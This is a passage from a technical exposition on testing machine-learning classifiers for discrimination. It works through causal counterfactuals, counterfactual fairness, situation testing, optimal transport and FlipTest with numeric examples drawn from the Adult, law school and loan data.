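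A supporter of Kohler-Hausmann could reply that the same application text can mean different things to an employer depending on the applicant's sex. An employer may assume that a woman took a two-year career gap for children, but that a man with the same gap was unemployed. Greiner and Rubin's approach can accommodate this, because the change in interpretation results from changing the perceived sex. That change is probably worth detecting for someone who wants to know whether an employer treats women differently. However, the approach doesn't show how much of the effect is due to assumptions about children.

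### Two kinds of comparator

Álvarez and Ruggieri agree with part of Kohler-Hausmann's criticism but want to keep counterfactual tests. They ask testers to state which of two comparators they are using. The one-attribute flip produces a *ceteris paribus* comparator, a person with everything else equal. An adjusted counterfactual produces a *mutatis mutandis* comparator, a person with all the appropriate adjustments made.

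They illustrate the difference with a university that grants tenure, a permanent post, solely on the number of publications. It refuses Clara, a mother with 12 papers, and Mike, who also has 12. It grants tenure to Vincent, who has 18. If all else is held equal, Clara's comparator is Mike, and her claim fails. But research on academic careers suggests that parenthood reduces mothers' output more than fathers'. If Clara would have written six more papers as a man, her adjusted comparator is Vincent, and the difference in outcome supports her claim.

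The definitions make the same distinction. Let a be the protected attribute of the person who complains, z all their other fields, and a′ and z′ the values for the comparator. Let d measure the distance between two sets of fields, and let ε be the largest distance that still counts as similar. With all else equal, the comparator must satisfy

d(z, z′) ≤ ε and a ≠ a′

With adjustments, it must satisfy

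d(g(z, a), z′) ≤ ε and a ≠ a′

where g estimates what the person's other fields would have been with the other value of the protected attribute. For Clara, z is 12 papers and g(z, a) is 18. The one-attribute flip is the case in which ε is zero and no adjustment takes place. Álvarez and Ruggieri stress that d is never purely technical, because choosing it means deciding which differences between people should matter.

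They don't claim either comparator is always better. The all-else-equal comparator can reveal direct discrimination and may be the only one available. They connect the adjusted comparator with indirect discrimination and with the view that EU law aims at substantive equality, which means changing unequal conditions as well as forbidding unequal treatment. Anyone who holds that view has reason to ask what Clara's career would have looked like without the burden that falls on mothers.

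But the comparison with Vincent doesn't show that the university treated Clara differently because she is a woman. It applied the same rule to everyone, and the gap arose before it counted her papers. To claim indirect discrimination, she would need evidence that the rule puts women at a disadvantage, and the university could then try to justify judging researchers by their publications. The adjusted comparator shows how such a disadvantage might affect one person, but it doesn't replace the group figures or the argument about justification.

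The result also depends on the estimate of how much motherhood reduces Clara's output. If the university requires 17 papers and motherhood reduces her output by only four, her adjusted comparator has 16 and doesn't get tenure either. An average can also be wrong about an individual. Adding six papers to every woman's record would include women without children, and the Supreme Court objected in *Manhart* to assuming that each woman fits a generalization about women. Unlike the pension plan in *Manhart*, a comparator used only as a test doesn't charge anyone a higher contribution, but a university that awarded tenure on the adjusted numbers could face the same objection.

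Álvarez and Ruggieri compared the two approaches on records of 21,790 law school applicants, using an artificial admissions rule that considers only university grades and an admission test score. The adjusted version uses a method they introduced in *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023). For each woman or non-white applicant, they compared the rejection rate of 50 similar applicants from the same group with that of 50 from the other group.

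| Attribute | Cases found with all else equal | Cases found after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 229 (2.4% of women) | 253 (2.65% of women) |
| Race | 61 (1.74% of non-white applicants) | 337 (9.61% of non-white applicants) |

The adjustment made a large difference for race and very little for sex. In the model, changing an applicant's sex hardly alters the grades and test score, while changing race alters them a lot. With groups of 25 instead of 50, the adjusted test found slightly fewer cases for sex, 106 compared with 117.

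The 229 cases found with all else equal have a different cause. The 50 men closest to a woman don't match her exactly, and some of them fall on the other side of the cutoff. Exact matches would have produced no cases, because the admissions rule doesn't use sex and must give the same decision to any two people with the same grades and score.

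## Building the counterfactual from a causal model

Alvarez and Ruggieri adjusted the law school records using a causal model, which specifies which fields influence others and by how much. A tester can use such a model to calculate what a woman's working hours would have been if she were a man, instead of choosing a number by hand. The calculation is mechanical once the model exists, but building the model is hard because the data can't confirm many of its assumptions.

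### A causal graph for Adult

A reasonable causal graph for the Adult data puts sex and age at the top and income at the bottom. Arrows run from causes to effects, and sex and age come first because nothing else in a person's record can change them.

| Field | Fields with an arrow into it |
|---|---|
| Sex | None |
| Age | None |
| Marital status | Sex, age |
| Education | Sex, age |
| Occupation | Sex, age, marital status, education |
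| Weekly hours | Sex, age, marital status, education, occupation |
| Income | All of the above |

Marital status, education, occupation and hours are mediators, variables through which sex and age can influence income. Setting the relationship field requires no causal theory, because a married man is a "Husband" and a married woman a "Wife" by definition. The classifier's decision is another variable in the model, and every field the classifier receives has an arrow to it. In an unaware classifier, no arrow runs directly from sex to the decision, but sex can still affect the decision through occupation or hours.

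Leaving an arrow out of the graph is also an assumption. Omitting the arrow from marital status to education assumes that nobody leaves university to get married, and omitting the one from hours to marital status assumes that long hours never end a marriage. Both assumptions are false for some people, and the tester has to judge whether the error is small enough to ignore. Adding an arrow from hours to marital status would create a loop, because marital status already influences hours, and the standard methods don't allow loops.

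The graph contains no numbers, so the tester also needs a structural equation for each field. This calculates the field's value from the fields that influence it and a background term, U, which stands for everything relevant that the data don't record. A simplified equation for weekly hours, with invented numbers, is

hours = 42 − 6 × female + U

where "female" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Men work 42 hours on average and women 36, and U is the number of hours by which a person differs from the average for their sex.

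### Counterfactual fairness in three steps

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, used causal models to define a standard for decisions about individuals. Let A be the protected attribute, X the other fields and Ŷ the classifier's prediction. Write Ŷ(a′) for the prediction that results when the tester sets A to a′ in the model and leaves the person's background terms alone. The classifier is counterfactually fair if, for every record, every prediction y and every alternative value a′,

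P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides are about the same person, who has record x and attribute a. If she is a woman, the right-hand side gives the prediction she would have received as a man, which may differ from the prediction for the men who share her record. Kusner and colleagues chose a standard for individuals because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. If a classifier strongly favoured half of all women and strongly penalized the other half, the average effect of sex could be zero.

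The calculation has three steps. Take a woman who works 40 hours a week.

1. Infer her background term. The equation gives 36 hours for an average woman, so her U is 4.
2. Set her sex to the other value, so that "female" is 0.
3. Recompute every field downstream of sex. With U still at 4, her hours as a man are 42 + 4 = 46.

Suppose an unaware classifier gives each applicant a score of 0.05 + hours/100 and accepts anyone who scores at least 0.50, so it requires at least 45 hours a week. The woman scores 0.45 and is refused. As a man she would work 46 hours, score 0.51 and be accepted, so the classifier is not counterfactually fair. The one-attribute flip would miss this because it leaves her hours at 40.

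Hours are a convenient example because the equation determines U exactly. Marital status has only a few values, so many values of the background term are compatible with being married. For a married woman, the model might give an 80% chance that her male counterfactual is married and a 20% chance that he is unmarried. The definition compares probabilities because a counterfactual can be uncertain in this way.

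Nobody could carry out the second step in real life, which is part of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection. Kusner and colleagues regard "set sex to male" as shorthand for many smaller changes, such as a different name on a job application. Each change might be possible on its own, even if nobody could make them all at once. This makes the step easier to interpret, but the tester still has to decide which changes to include.

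A developer can meet the standard by using only fields that are not downstream of sex, but in Adult that leaves little more than age, race and country of birth. Alternatively, the developer can use the background terms. In the example, a score of 0.47 + U/100 gives the woman 0.51, and the score stays the same when the model changes her sex to male. However, calculating U from hours requires the applicant's sex as an input.

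Kusner and colleagues make the same point with car insurance. They imagine that aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one racial group also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges that group. In a linear model, an insurer that also knows the driver's race can remove the part of the colour preference linked to race and charge only for aggression.

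A counterfactually fair classifier can therefore fail the one-attribute flip. If a tester changes the woman's sex but leaves her hours at 40, the classifier infers a U of −2 and lowers the score from 0.51 to 0.45, so the pair counts as discriminatory. In effect, the classifier adds six hours to every woman's total, and a U.S. employer that used it could expect the objection from *Manhart* that it treats individuals according to the average for their sex.

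This kind of fairness makes predictions somewhat less accurate. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades from the law school data described earlier, which come from a survey of 163 US schools. The typical error was 0.873 with every field and 0.894 without race and sex. Two counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.918 and 0.929, about 5% and 6% higher than with every field. To check the fairness of the ordinary models, they assumed that one of their own causal models was true. The experiment therefore gives useful evidence about how much accuracy is lost, but little evidence about whether the counterfactuals are right.

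### Which paths to let through

The 46-hour counterpart includes every effect of sex on hours. An employer might reply that women in these data tend to choose occupations with shorter weeks, and that the employer is not responsible for that choice. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) provides a way to state this defence precisely. The analyst may label a field as a resolving variable, meaning that the protected attribute influences it in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. The paper treats the choice of department in the Berkeley admissions case as resolving.

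To see what this does to the woman's case, let T be the usual working week in a person's occupation, and split the equation for hours in two:

T = 42 − 4 × female + U₁

hours = T − 2 × female + U₂

Being female now lowers weekly hours by four through occupation and by two directly, for the same total of six as before. If the usual week in the woman's occupation is 39 hours, then U₁ is 1 and U₂ is 3, which add up to the earlier U of 4.

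| Version of the woman's record | Usual week in occupation | Her hours | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she is | 39 | 40 | 0.45 | Refused |
| As a man, with both paths changed | 43 | 46 | 0.51 | Accepted |
| As a man, with her own occupation | 39 | 42 | 0.47 | Refused |
| With only the path through occupation changed | 43 | 44 | 0.49 | Refused |

If the tester treats occupation as resolving, the woman keeps her occupation and the classifier refuses her in both the actual and the counterfactual case. The evidence of discrimination against her disappears, although neither the data nor the classifier has changed. The last row is for a tester with the opposite view, who thinks that barriers keep women out of some occupations but accepts the remaining two-hour difference. Changing only the path through occupation doesn't change the decision either.

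The rows isolate what statisticians call path-specific effects, the effects of sex along some paths but not others. Kusner and colleagues adapt their definition to these effects by holding the fields on acceptable paths at their actual values. In discussing Berkeley, they judge the choice of course acceptable if the applicant controls it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would dispute this, because they regard the association of men with mathematics as part of what sex means. A causal graph can't settle that disagreement. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes the choice of labels as a matter of "deliberate judgment calls".

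Kilbertus and colleagues define unresolved discrimination as the existence of at least one path in the causal graph from the protected attribute to the decision that doesn't pass through a resolving variable. The criterion therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone's decision changes. If the tester labels occupation but not hours as resolving, the direct path from sex to hours remains, so the classifier fails even though it refuses the woman in both versions. Labelling hours as resolving too guarantees that the classifier passes, because hours are its only input and every path to the decision goes through them.

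Resolving variables suit a sceptical analyst, who distrusts every path from sex to the decision unless there is a reason to accept it. Kilbertus and colleagues also describe a more benevolent approach, in which analysts label certain fields as proxy variables and accept every path that doesn't pass through one. "Proxy variable" is a narrower term than "proxy feature". Weekly hours are a proxy feature because they carry information about sex, but an analyst may still consider them a fair basis for a decision. "Husband" and "Wife" are more natural candidates for proxy variables.

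Deleting a proxy variable doesn't always remove its influence. Suppose each year of maternity leave reduces work experience by one year, and an employer decides that leave must not affect hiring. A classifier that receives only experience will still penalize leave. Adding years of leave to years of experience corrects this, so that a woman with nine years of experience and one of leave counts as having ten. The classifier then needs the leave field, which the employer might have been inclined to delete. Kilbertus and colleagues derive corrections of this kind for linear models. If a proxy P changes a field X by β per unit, the classifier should use X − βP. In this example, β is −1.

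### Keeping a person's rank

The equation for hours assumes the same six-hour gap between men and women for everybody, so it can produce negative hours, like the fixed subtraction described earlier. A tester can avoid this by keeping a person's rank instead of their distance from the average.

The software package fairadapt, written for the statistical language R, takes this approach. If a woman works more hours than 70% of women, her male counterpart works more than 70% of men. Written as a formula, the new value h′ satisfies

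P(hours ≥ h | woman) = P(hours ≥ h′ | man)

If 70% of men work less than 45 hours, the woman who works 40 becomes a man who works 45. With the score above, he would get exactly 0.50, just enough for the classifier to accept him. Because h′ comes from the hours that men actually work, it can't be negative.

Fairadapt adjusts one field at a time, in the order of the causal graph. In one of its examples, university admission, sex influences both a person's school record and their admission test result, and the school record also influences the test result. Suppose a man had a better school record than 70% of men, but a better test result than only 40% of the men with the same school record. Fairadapt first gives him a school record better than that of 70% of women. It then gives him a test result better than that of 40% of the women with that new record.

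Ranking people among those with the same school record keeps the fields consistent. If fairadapt ranked each field separately, it could combine a school record and a test result that are both common among women but rarely occur together. Sequential transport, a method of matching people across groups, also moves through a graph in this way. Users of fairadapt can mark variables as resolving, and these keep their original values unless something above them in the graph requires a change that the user regards as unfair.

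On artificial data for the admission example, fairadapt reduced the difference between men's and women's average final scores from 0.70 to 0.08. Fairadapt is designed to reduce this difference, so the result is not evidence that any particular student received the right counterpart. The method assumes that a person would rank the same among the other sex as they do among their own. A woman who works longer than most women because she is unusually ambitious might well work longer than most men if she were a man, but one who does so because she has no children might not, since children may have less effect on men's hours.

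Ranks are also less precise when many people share a value. Suppose 30% of women work less than 40 hours, half work exactly 40 and 20% work more. A woman who works 40 could have any rank between the 30th and the 80th percentile, and her male counterpart's hours depend on which one the method picks. Occupation has no natural order, so it is unclear what a rank would mean.

### Comparing two groups of neighbours

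A single counterfactual is only one estimate, and a court may want to know whether the difference in treatment is part of a pattern. Counterfactual situation testing, which Alvarez and Ruggieri applied to the law school data, therefore compares two groups of real applicants. If a woman complains, the tester first finds the k women whose records are most similar to hers, who form the control group. The tester then builds her adjusted counterfactual and finds the k men whose records are most similar to it, who form the test group. Standard situation testing compares men with the woman's actual record instead.

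Let p_c be the share of the control group that the classifier refuses, and p_t the share of the test group. The evidence of discrimination is the difference, Δp = p_c − p_t, with a margin of error of

z√([p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)] / k)

For example, if the classifier refuses 8 of 15 women and 3 of 15 men, Δp is 0.33. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, z is 1.645 and the margin is 0.27, so the difference is statistically significant. Because the neighbours are real applicants, the classifier doesn't have to extrapolate to records unlike those it has seen. But when no real man resembles the counterfactual, the nearest men may be poor matches unless the tester sets a maximum distance.

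Alvarez and Ruggieri first tried the method on 5,000 invented loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. Since they generated the data, they knew the causal model. Being a woman lowered an applicant's annual salary by $15,000 on average, and it lowered her bank balance both directly and through her salary. The bank ignored sex and approved anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeded $225,000. It refused 60.9% of the women. After the adjustment, it would have refused 38.7% of them, close to the 39.2% of men it refused.

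The table shows how many cases each method found when each group had 15 people. The law school results use the artificial admissions rule described earlier, so Alvarez and Ruggieri chose the decision rule in both experiments.

| Data and attribute | Standard method | Standard method, significant only | Counterfactual method | Counterfactual method, significant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented loans, sex | 55 | 44 | 288 | 272 |
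| Law school, race | 33 | 28 | 256 | 244 |
| Law school, sex | 77 | 57 | 78 | 43 |

The counterfactual method found about five times as many cases as the standard method in the loan data and nearly eight times as many for race. For sex in the law school data, it found only one more case, and fewer significant ones, again because sex hardly affects grades and test scores in that causal model.

In the loan data, the counterfactual method found 233 cases that the standard method missed. In these cases, the bank refused on average 92% of the women in the control group and 99% of the men with similar finances, but only 5% of the men who resembled the adjusted counterfactuals. The bank was therefore treating men and women with the same finances alike. The method counted these cases because, in the causal model, the women's weaker finances result from their sex.

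Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that the test can sound like "a self-fulfilling prophecy". If the model includes a large effect of sex on salary and the classifier relies on salary, the test will usually find cases. They reply that these cases are only initial evidence of indirect discrimination, and that the bank may still justify its use of salary. This is a fair reply, but finding more cases doesn't mean the method is more accurate, because nobody has an independent list of the women who suffered discrimination to check it against.

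Some of the cases may be women who got the loan. Under counterfactual fairness, 376 women in the loan data were victims, because the bank refused them but would have accepted their counterparts. When Alvarez and Ruggieri included each woman and her counterpart in the groups, their method found all 376 and another 44. In those 44 cases, the bank made the same decision about the woman and her counterpart, and it would have accepted applicants with the average finances of either group. These women were close enough to the threshold that the bank refused some of their neighbours. Finding such cases may be useful to someone looking for patterns, but a woman who received a loan would have little reason to complain about the decision.

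The count also depends on the size of the groups. With 250 people in each, the counterfactual method found 534 cases in the loan data and the standard method found 204. As the groups grow, they include people less like the complainant. If they included everyone, every woman's result would equal the overall gap in refusal rates between women and men, which is what a test of demographic parity measures.

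### Wrong graphs and hidden causes

All these methods take the causal model as given, although different models can fit the same data. Suppose married people in a dataset work longer hours than unmarried people. Marriage may lead people to work more, or long hours may make it easier to marry by raising income. Changing a person's marital status in the counterfactual also changes their hours if the model uses the first explanation, but not if it uses the second.

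Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no test relying on the data alone can always detect unresolved discrimination, because two graphs can generate the same data even though only one of them contains such discrimination. Kusner and colleagues add that even experiments on every variable generally can't confirm the structural equations, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results. They recommend treating a model as provisional and revising it when new evidence contradicts it.

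In the Adult dataset, men are far more likely than women to be married, although the country had as many wives as husbands. Much of this difference must come from how people entered the dataset, which the causal graph doesn't represent. A model with an arrow from sex to marital status will therefore treat the whole difference as an effect of sex, and will turn most husbands into unmarried women.

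A hidden common cause can mislead the tester even when every arrow points the right way. People who care for a relative may choose occupations with short weeks and also work less than their colleagues. If the data don't record caring duties, the model will attribute too much of the difference in hours to occupation. Suppose an extra hour in an occupation's usual week adds a quarter of an hour to a person's own week, not the full hour in the equations above. Then occupation accounts for one hour of the six-hour difference between men and women, and the direct path accounts for five.

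With both paths changed, the woman who works 40 hours still becomes a man who works 46, because the total gap hasn't changed. But if she keeps her occupation, she now becomes a man who works 45 hours instead of the earlier 42, and the classifier accepts her. The hidden cause affects only the path-specific result in this example, but it can also affect the total in models with more complicated equations.

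Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, developed a way to measure how far such hidden causes could distort the results. They start with a model in which the background terms for different fields are unrelated, and train a predictor that is counterfactually fair if the model is correct. They then let those terms be correlated, as they would be if the fields had a hidden common cause, recompute the counterfactuals, and measure how much the predictions for the same people now differ.

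Analysts can't determine the true correlation from the data, so the method searches for the largest difference that any correlation up to a chosen limit could produce. They can also choose an unacceptable level of unfairness and find the weakest correlation that could cause it. Experts then have to judge whether a hidden cause of that strength is plausible. For the law school model, they might consider what, apart from race, could raise both a student's grades and admission test score.

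Kilbertus and colleagues found that even strong hidden causes damaged the fairness of these predictors less than that of ordinary ones, whether or not the ordinary ones used the protected attribute. This is encouraging for developers who want a fairer classifier but less reassuring for testers, because a predictor can be fairer than others even when the counterfactuals for many individuals are wrong. The method also assumes that the arrows in the original graph are correct, so it doesn't measure the damage from a reversed or missing arrow.

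A published analysis of Adult shows how much can depend on which fields are in the graph. Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction* presents a software package for causal tests of fairness and uses it to divide the gap between the sexes into direct and indirect effects. Women were 20.3 percentage points less likely than men to be predicted to earn more than 50,000 dollars. The analysis attributes 16.5 points to the direct effect of sex and 3.9 to its effects through education and occupation (the sum differs slightly because of rounding).

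Mahajan interprets the direct part as disparate treatment, but the only mediators are years of education and occupation. Any effect of sex through marital status or weekly hours therefore counts as direct. Both fields differ between the sexes and help predict income, so a model that included them as mediators would probably give a smaller direct effect. Following an earlier study, the graph also includes country of residence as a cause of sex. This makes little biological sense, although the link could represent migration if most workers from some countries are men. The analysis attributes none of the gap to this path.

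The package can also change the sex of individual women in a causal model and compare the predictions before and after. On Adult, this raised the predicted chance of a high income by only two or three percentage points. If this test and the division of the gap used the same model and scale, they should roughly agree, because the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect of sex. The division gave about 20 points and the individual test about 3, which is a good reason not to rely on either alone.

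Alvarez and Ruggieri suggest that the people involved should agree on a causal model before the test, and consider the model's literal truth secondary. Agreement would make the result easier to accept, but it may be hard to reach. For example, a bank has an interest in treating salary as a resolving variable, which a woman it has refused has reason to dispute. If they can't agree, the tester can run the test with each side's graph and report which decisions change under both.

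It also helps to report how large an effect must be to change the decision. The woman who works 40 hours a week needs 45 to be accepted, so the decision changes if the paths that the tester counts as unfair reduce her hours by at least five. The two sides can then argue about whether the effect is that large.

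## Matching people across groups without a full causal model

If the two sides in a dispute can't agree on a causal model, the tester can still use a matching method to find a real man in the data who corresponds to a particular woman. Matching methods make few or no assumptions about what causes what. But the tester has to choose a rule for matching people, and that choice can change the result as much as the choice of causal graph can.

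### Matching by percentile

When matching on only one field, the tester can keep a person's percentile, as fairadapt does, without a causal graph. Suppose that women work 36 hours a week on average and men 42, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that hours in each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, with a standard deviation of 10 for women and 8 for men. A woman at the 70th percentile of women works 41.2 hours. Her counterpart is a man at the 70th percentile of men, who works 46.2.

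The rule is

T(x) = F₁⁻¹(F₀(x))

where F₀(x) is the share of women who work x hours or fewer, and F₁⁻¹ converts a share back into men's hours. For two normal curves it simplifies to T(x) = 42 + (8/10)(x − 36).

| Woman's hours | Her percentile | Counterpart's hours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2nd | 26 | 10 |
| 36 | 50th | 42 | 6 |
| 41.2 | 70th | 46.2 | 5 |
| 56 | 98th | 58 | 2 |

If men's and women's hours varied equally, every woman would gain exactly six hours, the same as in the causal equation.

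Matching by percentile also keeps the sum of squared differences within pairs as small as possible. Suppose two women work 30 and 40 hours and two men work 36 and 50. Pairing them in order gives differences of 6 and 10, whose squares add up to 136. Pairing them the other way gives differences of 20 and 4, whose squares add up to 416.

### Optimal transport with several fields

Applying the percentile rule to each field separately can combine values that rarely occur together. Optimal transport avoids this by matching whole records. With n women and n men, it considers every way of pairing each woman with a different man and picks the one that minimizes

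(1/n) Σ c(xᵢ, f(xᵢ))

where xᵢ is a woman's record, f(xᵢ) is the record of the man paired with her, and c is the cost, a measure of how different the two records are. Every man appears exactly once, so the altered records have the same mix of hours, occupations and marriages as the real men. If the groups differ in size, the method divides people into fractions. Adult has about twice as many men as women, so each woman's counterpart would be a weighted mixture of at least two men.

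De Lara and colleagues applied the method to the height and weight of 247 men and 260 women. It mapped a man of 190 cm and 80 kg to a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg. They did not have to specify how sex affects height or how height affects weight.

The tester does have to specify the cost, and this can decide the outcome. Take two women and two men, and a classifier that accepts anyone who works more than 40 hours a week:

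| | Weekly hours | Years of education | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 35 | 12 | Refused |
| Beth | 45 | 16 | Accepted |
| Carl | 45 | 12 | Accepted |
| Dan | 35 | 16 | Refused |

If an hour of work counts the same as a year of education, Anna's distance is 4 from Dan and 10 from Carl. The pairing with the smallest total distance is Anna with Dan and Beth with Carl, and no decision changes. But people's hours usually vary far more than their years of education, so a tester might divide each difference by the field's standard deviation. With standard deviations of 12 hours and 2.5 years, Anna's distance is 1.6 from Dan and 0.83 from Carl. The pairing with the smallest total distance is now Anna with Carl and Beth with Dan, and both decisions change, even though the people and the classifier are the same.

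Fields such as age need particular care. If the women in a dataset are older than the men, the method may turn a woman of 55 into a man of 45, and a changed decision could then be due to age rather than sex. A tester can prevent this by matching only people of similar age.

Testing for age discrimination takes more work because each pair of ages needs its own matching. The 74 ages from 17 to 90 would require 2,701 matchings, while three age bands would require three. Matching 30-year-olds with today's 60-year-olds also produces the "born earlier" version of an older person.

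### FlipTest

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) uses optimal transport to test for discrimination. It matches a woman with a male counterpart and compares the classifier's decisions on the two, rather than changing only her recorded sex. The test therefore also works on classifiers that don't take sex as an input.

An exact matching covers only the people in the sample, and it can change a lot when the sample changes. Black and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 500 artificial records and found that the same record received quite different counterparts depending on which others were in the sample. They therefore trained a neural network, the generator G, to produce a male record from a woman's. A second network, D, learns to give low scores to real men's records and high scores to generated ones. The generator tries to minimize

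L = (1/n) Σ D(G(xᵢ)) + (λ/n) Σ c(xᵢ, G(xᵢ))

The first term is low when the generated records look like those of real men. The second is low when each generated record resembles the woman's record it was made from, and λ sets the weight of this term. For c, Black and colleagues add up the differences in all the fields and square the total. They prove that a generator that reproduced the men's records exactly while minimizing this loss would give the optimal matching, though in practice the generator only comes close.

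The tester then sorts the women whose decision differs from their counterpart's into two "flipsets". The positive flipset contains the women whom the classifier accepts but whose counterparts it rejects, and the negative flipset contains the women whom it rejects but whose counterparts it accepts. If the groups are equal in size and matched exactly, the difference in size between the flipsets equals the difference between the numbers of women and men accepted, so the flipsets are the same size exactly when the classifier satisfies demographic parity. Even then, large flipsets can reveal that the classifier favours some women and penalizes others.

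Black and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data on job applicants that recorded only hair length and work experience. The classifier was a linear model trained to hire men and women at similar rates without using applicants' sex as an input. It hired 27% of 10,000 men and 30% of 10,000 women.

| | Women rejected, counterpart hired | Women hired, counterpart rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Number of women | 715 | 1,215 |
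| Average experience compared with counterpart | 1.3 standard deviations less | 0.6 standard deviations less |
| Average hair length compared with counterpart | 0.5 standard deviations longer | 1.6 standard deviations longer |

The classifier had brought men's and women's hiring rates closer together by rewarding long hair, which is more common among women. This helped long-haired applicants of both sexes and hurt short-haired ones. The model's weights confirm this: 1.4 for hair and 1.2 for experience. Comparing hiring rates would have revealed little wrong.

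The 715 rejected women don't necessarily have a complaint, because their counterparts had much more experience, which an employer may usually take into account. Black and colleagues present the flipsets as a starting point for investigation and suggest that the classifier may discriminate against some men, who lose jobs because of their short hair.

These figures also show that the matching was imperfect. The flipsets differ in size by 500 women, or 5% of the 10,000, but the hiring rates differ by only about three percentage points. A second generator, which turned men into women, gave flipsets of 774 and 1,075. The difference of 301 fits the hiring rates much better.

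### A planted bias and a check for noise

Black and colleagues also tested a classifier that they had deliberately biased. They used data from the Chicago police on people's risk of involvement in a shooting, and built a rule that labels someone high risk if

−53 × age + 25 × narcotics arrests > 65

with both fields measured in standard deviations from the average. Narcotics arrests are correlated with race in these data and are arguably a poorer guide to violence than arrests for violent offences.

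The rule labelled 3,683 Black people high risk, and 1,290 of them (35%) had a white counterpart whom it labelled low risk. Of the 37,877 Black people it labelled low risk, only four had a high-risk counterpart. Black and colleagues then ranked the fields by how much they differed between the 1,290 people and their counterparts, and narcotics arrests came first. The test therefore found both the bias and its source, although such a strong bias is easier to find than most.

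Some changed decisions come from errors in the generator. Black and colleagues estimated how many by creating two groups that differed only in fields the classifier didn't use, so a perfect matching would have changed no decisions. They made the task harder by training the classifier on random labels, which gave it a very irregular boundary between acceptance and rejection. Among 10,000 records, 167 changed from accepted to rejected and 148 from rejected to accepted.

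The paper describes each of these numbers as about 3% of the data, but they are 1.7% and 1.5% of 10,000. The 3% is correct as a share of the roughly 5,300 accepted and 4,700 rejected records, or as the total for both kinds of change. In the hiring test, 19.3% of the women were in one flipset or the other, so noise of this size can't explain the result. But the check used simple artificial groups, and a generator may make more mistakes with data like Adult.

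### When transport agrees with a causal model

Optimal transport is designed to find similar people, so it may seem surprising that it can give the same answer as a causal model. De Lara and colleagues prove that it does under these conditions:

- The causal graph has no loops.
- No other field influences the protected attribute, and no hidden cause influences both it and the other fields.
- A person's record determines their background terms exactly, as a woman's hours determined U in the earlier example.
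- The fields are continuous, with no single value shared by many people, and have a finite variance.
- The cost is the squared straight-line distance between records.
- The causal model's rule for turning women into men is the gradient of a convex function.

The last condition generalizes increasing functions to several fields. With one field, it means that if one woman works more than another, her counterpart also works more than the other woman's counterpart. With several, it means that exchanging counterparts among the women cannot reduce the total squared distance between the women and their counterparts. Linear models with added background terms always satisfy the condition because they move every woman by the same amount.

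An effect that depends on another field can break it. Suppose that being a man adds the square of a person's training level to their weekly overtime:

| | Training level | Overtime as a woman | Overtime as a man, by the causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fay | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The causal model adds one hour for Eve and four for Fay and leaves their training unchanged, for a total squared distance of 1 + 16 = 17. If they exchange counterparts, the squared distances are 5 for Eve and 10 for Fay, for a total of 15. Optimal transport would therefore give Eve a counterpart with more training and Fay one with less, although sex has no effect on training in this model.

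The theorem's conditions are hard to meet with data like Adult. Marital status and occupation aren't continuous, and many people work exactly 40 hours a week. Adult also includes only people with jobs, and if the reasons for having a job differ between men and women, sex will be related to the background terms. A tester can still use optimal transport, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the counterparts are causally correct.

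Black and colleagues compared transport with the causal model of Kusner and colleagues on the law school data. They used each method to generate a white counterpart for each Black applicant, and tested a classifier that predicts whether a student's first-year grades will be in the top half. The classifier rejected every Black applicant. It accepted 811 of the white counterparts generated with the causal model and 835 of those generated with transport. The similar counts mean only that the classifier accepted about as many counterparts from each method, not that the methods produced similar counterparts. The average increase in the admission test score was 1.88 standard deviations with the causal model and 1.43 with transport.

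De Lara and colleagues also warn that testers could abuse the freedom to choose a matching. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, a tester can pair accepted women with accepted men and rejected women with rejected men, so that no decision changes. In the hiring example, where acceptance rates are only roughly equal, this pairing would reduce changed decisions from 1,930 to about 300. The tester should therefore choose the cost before seeing the decisions and be able to defend it.

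### Sequential transport

Testers who know the order in which the fields influence each other, but not the equations, can match one field at a time. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025) call this sequential transport in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*. Like fairadapt, it changes fields in the order given by a causal graph, keeping the person's percentile for each field among people who are similar in the fields that influence it.

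This shows how much each field contributes. Fernandes Machado and colleagues use the example of an invented person with two fields and a score of 18.2%. The table shows how the score changes, in percentage points, under two assumptions about the order. The totals differ slightly because of rounding.

| Step | If the first field influences the second | If the second field influences the first |
|---|---|---|
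| Change only the group | −10.7 | −10.7 |
| Adjust the field that comes first in the graph | +15.6 | +14.5 |
| Adjust the remaining field | +38.2 | +34.2 |
| Final score | 61.4% | 56.3% |

Flipping one attribute would have lowered this person's score, but the adjusted counterfactual has a much higher score. The score also depends on the order of the fields. With a threshold of 60%, the classifier would accept the counterpart produced by one order and reject the counterpart produced by the other. Ordinary optimal transport, which assumes no order, gave a score of 56.5%.

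Fernandes Machado and colleagues also tested adding a false arrow to the graph and found that the counterparts hardly changed. However, the two fields in that test were unrelated within each group, so taking one into account made little difference to the other. A false arrow between closely related fields could distort the counterparts more.

They also applied the method to the law school data, with an arrow from university grades to the admission test. The table shows the average rise in the predicted chance of above-average grades when they changed Black applicants into white ones.

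| Classifier | Sequential transport | Optimal transport | Fairadapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives race | 0.372 | 0.373 | 0.381 |
| Does not receive race | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.192 |

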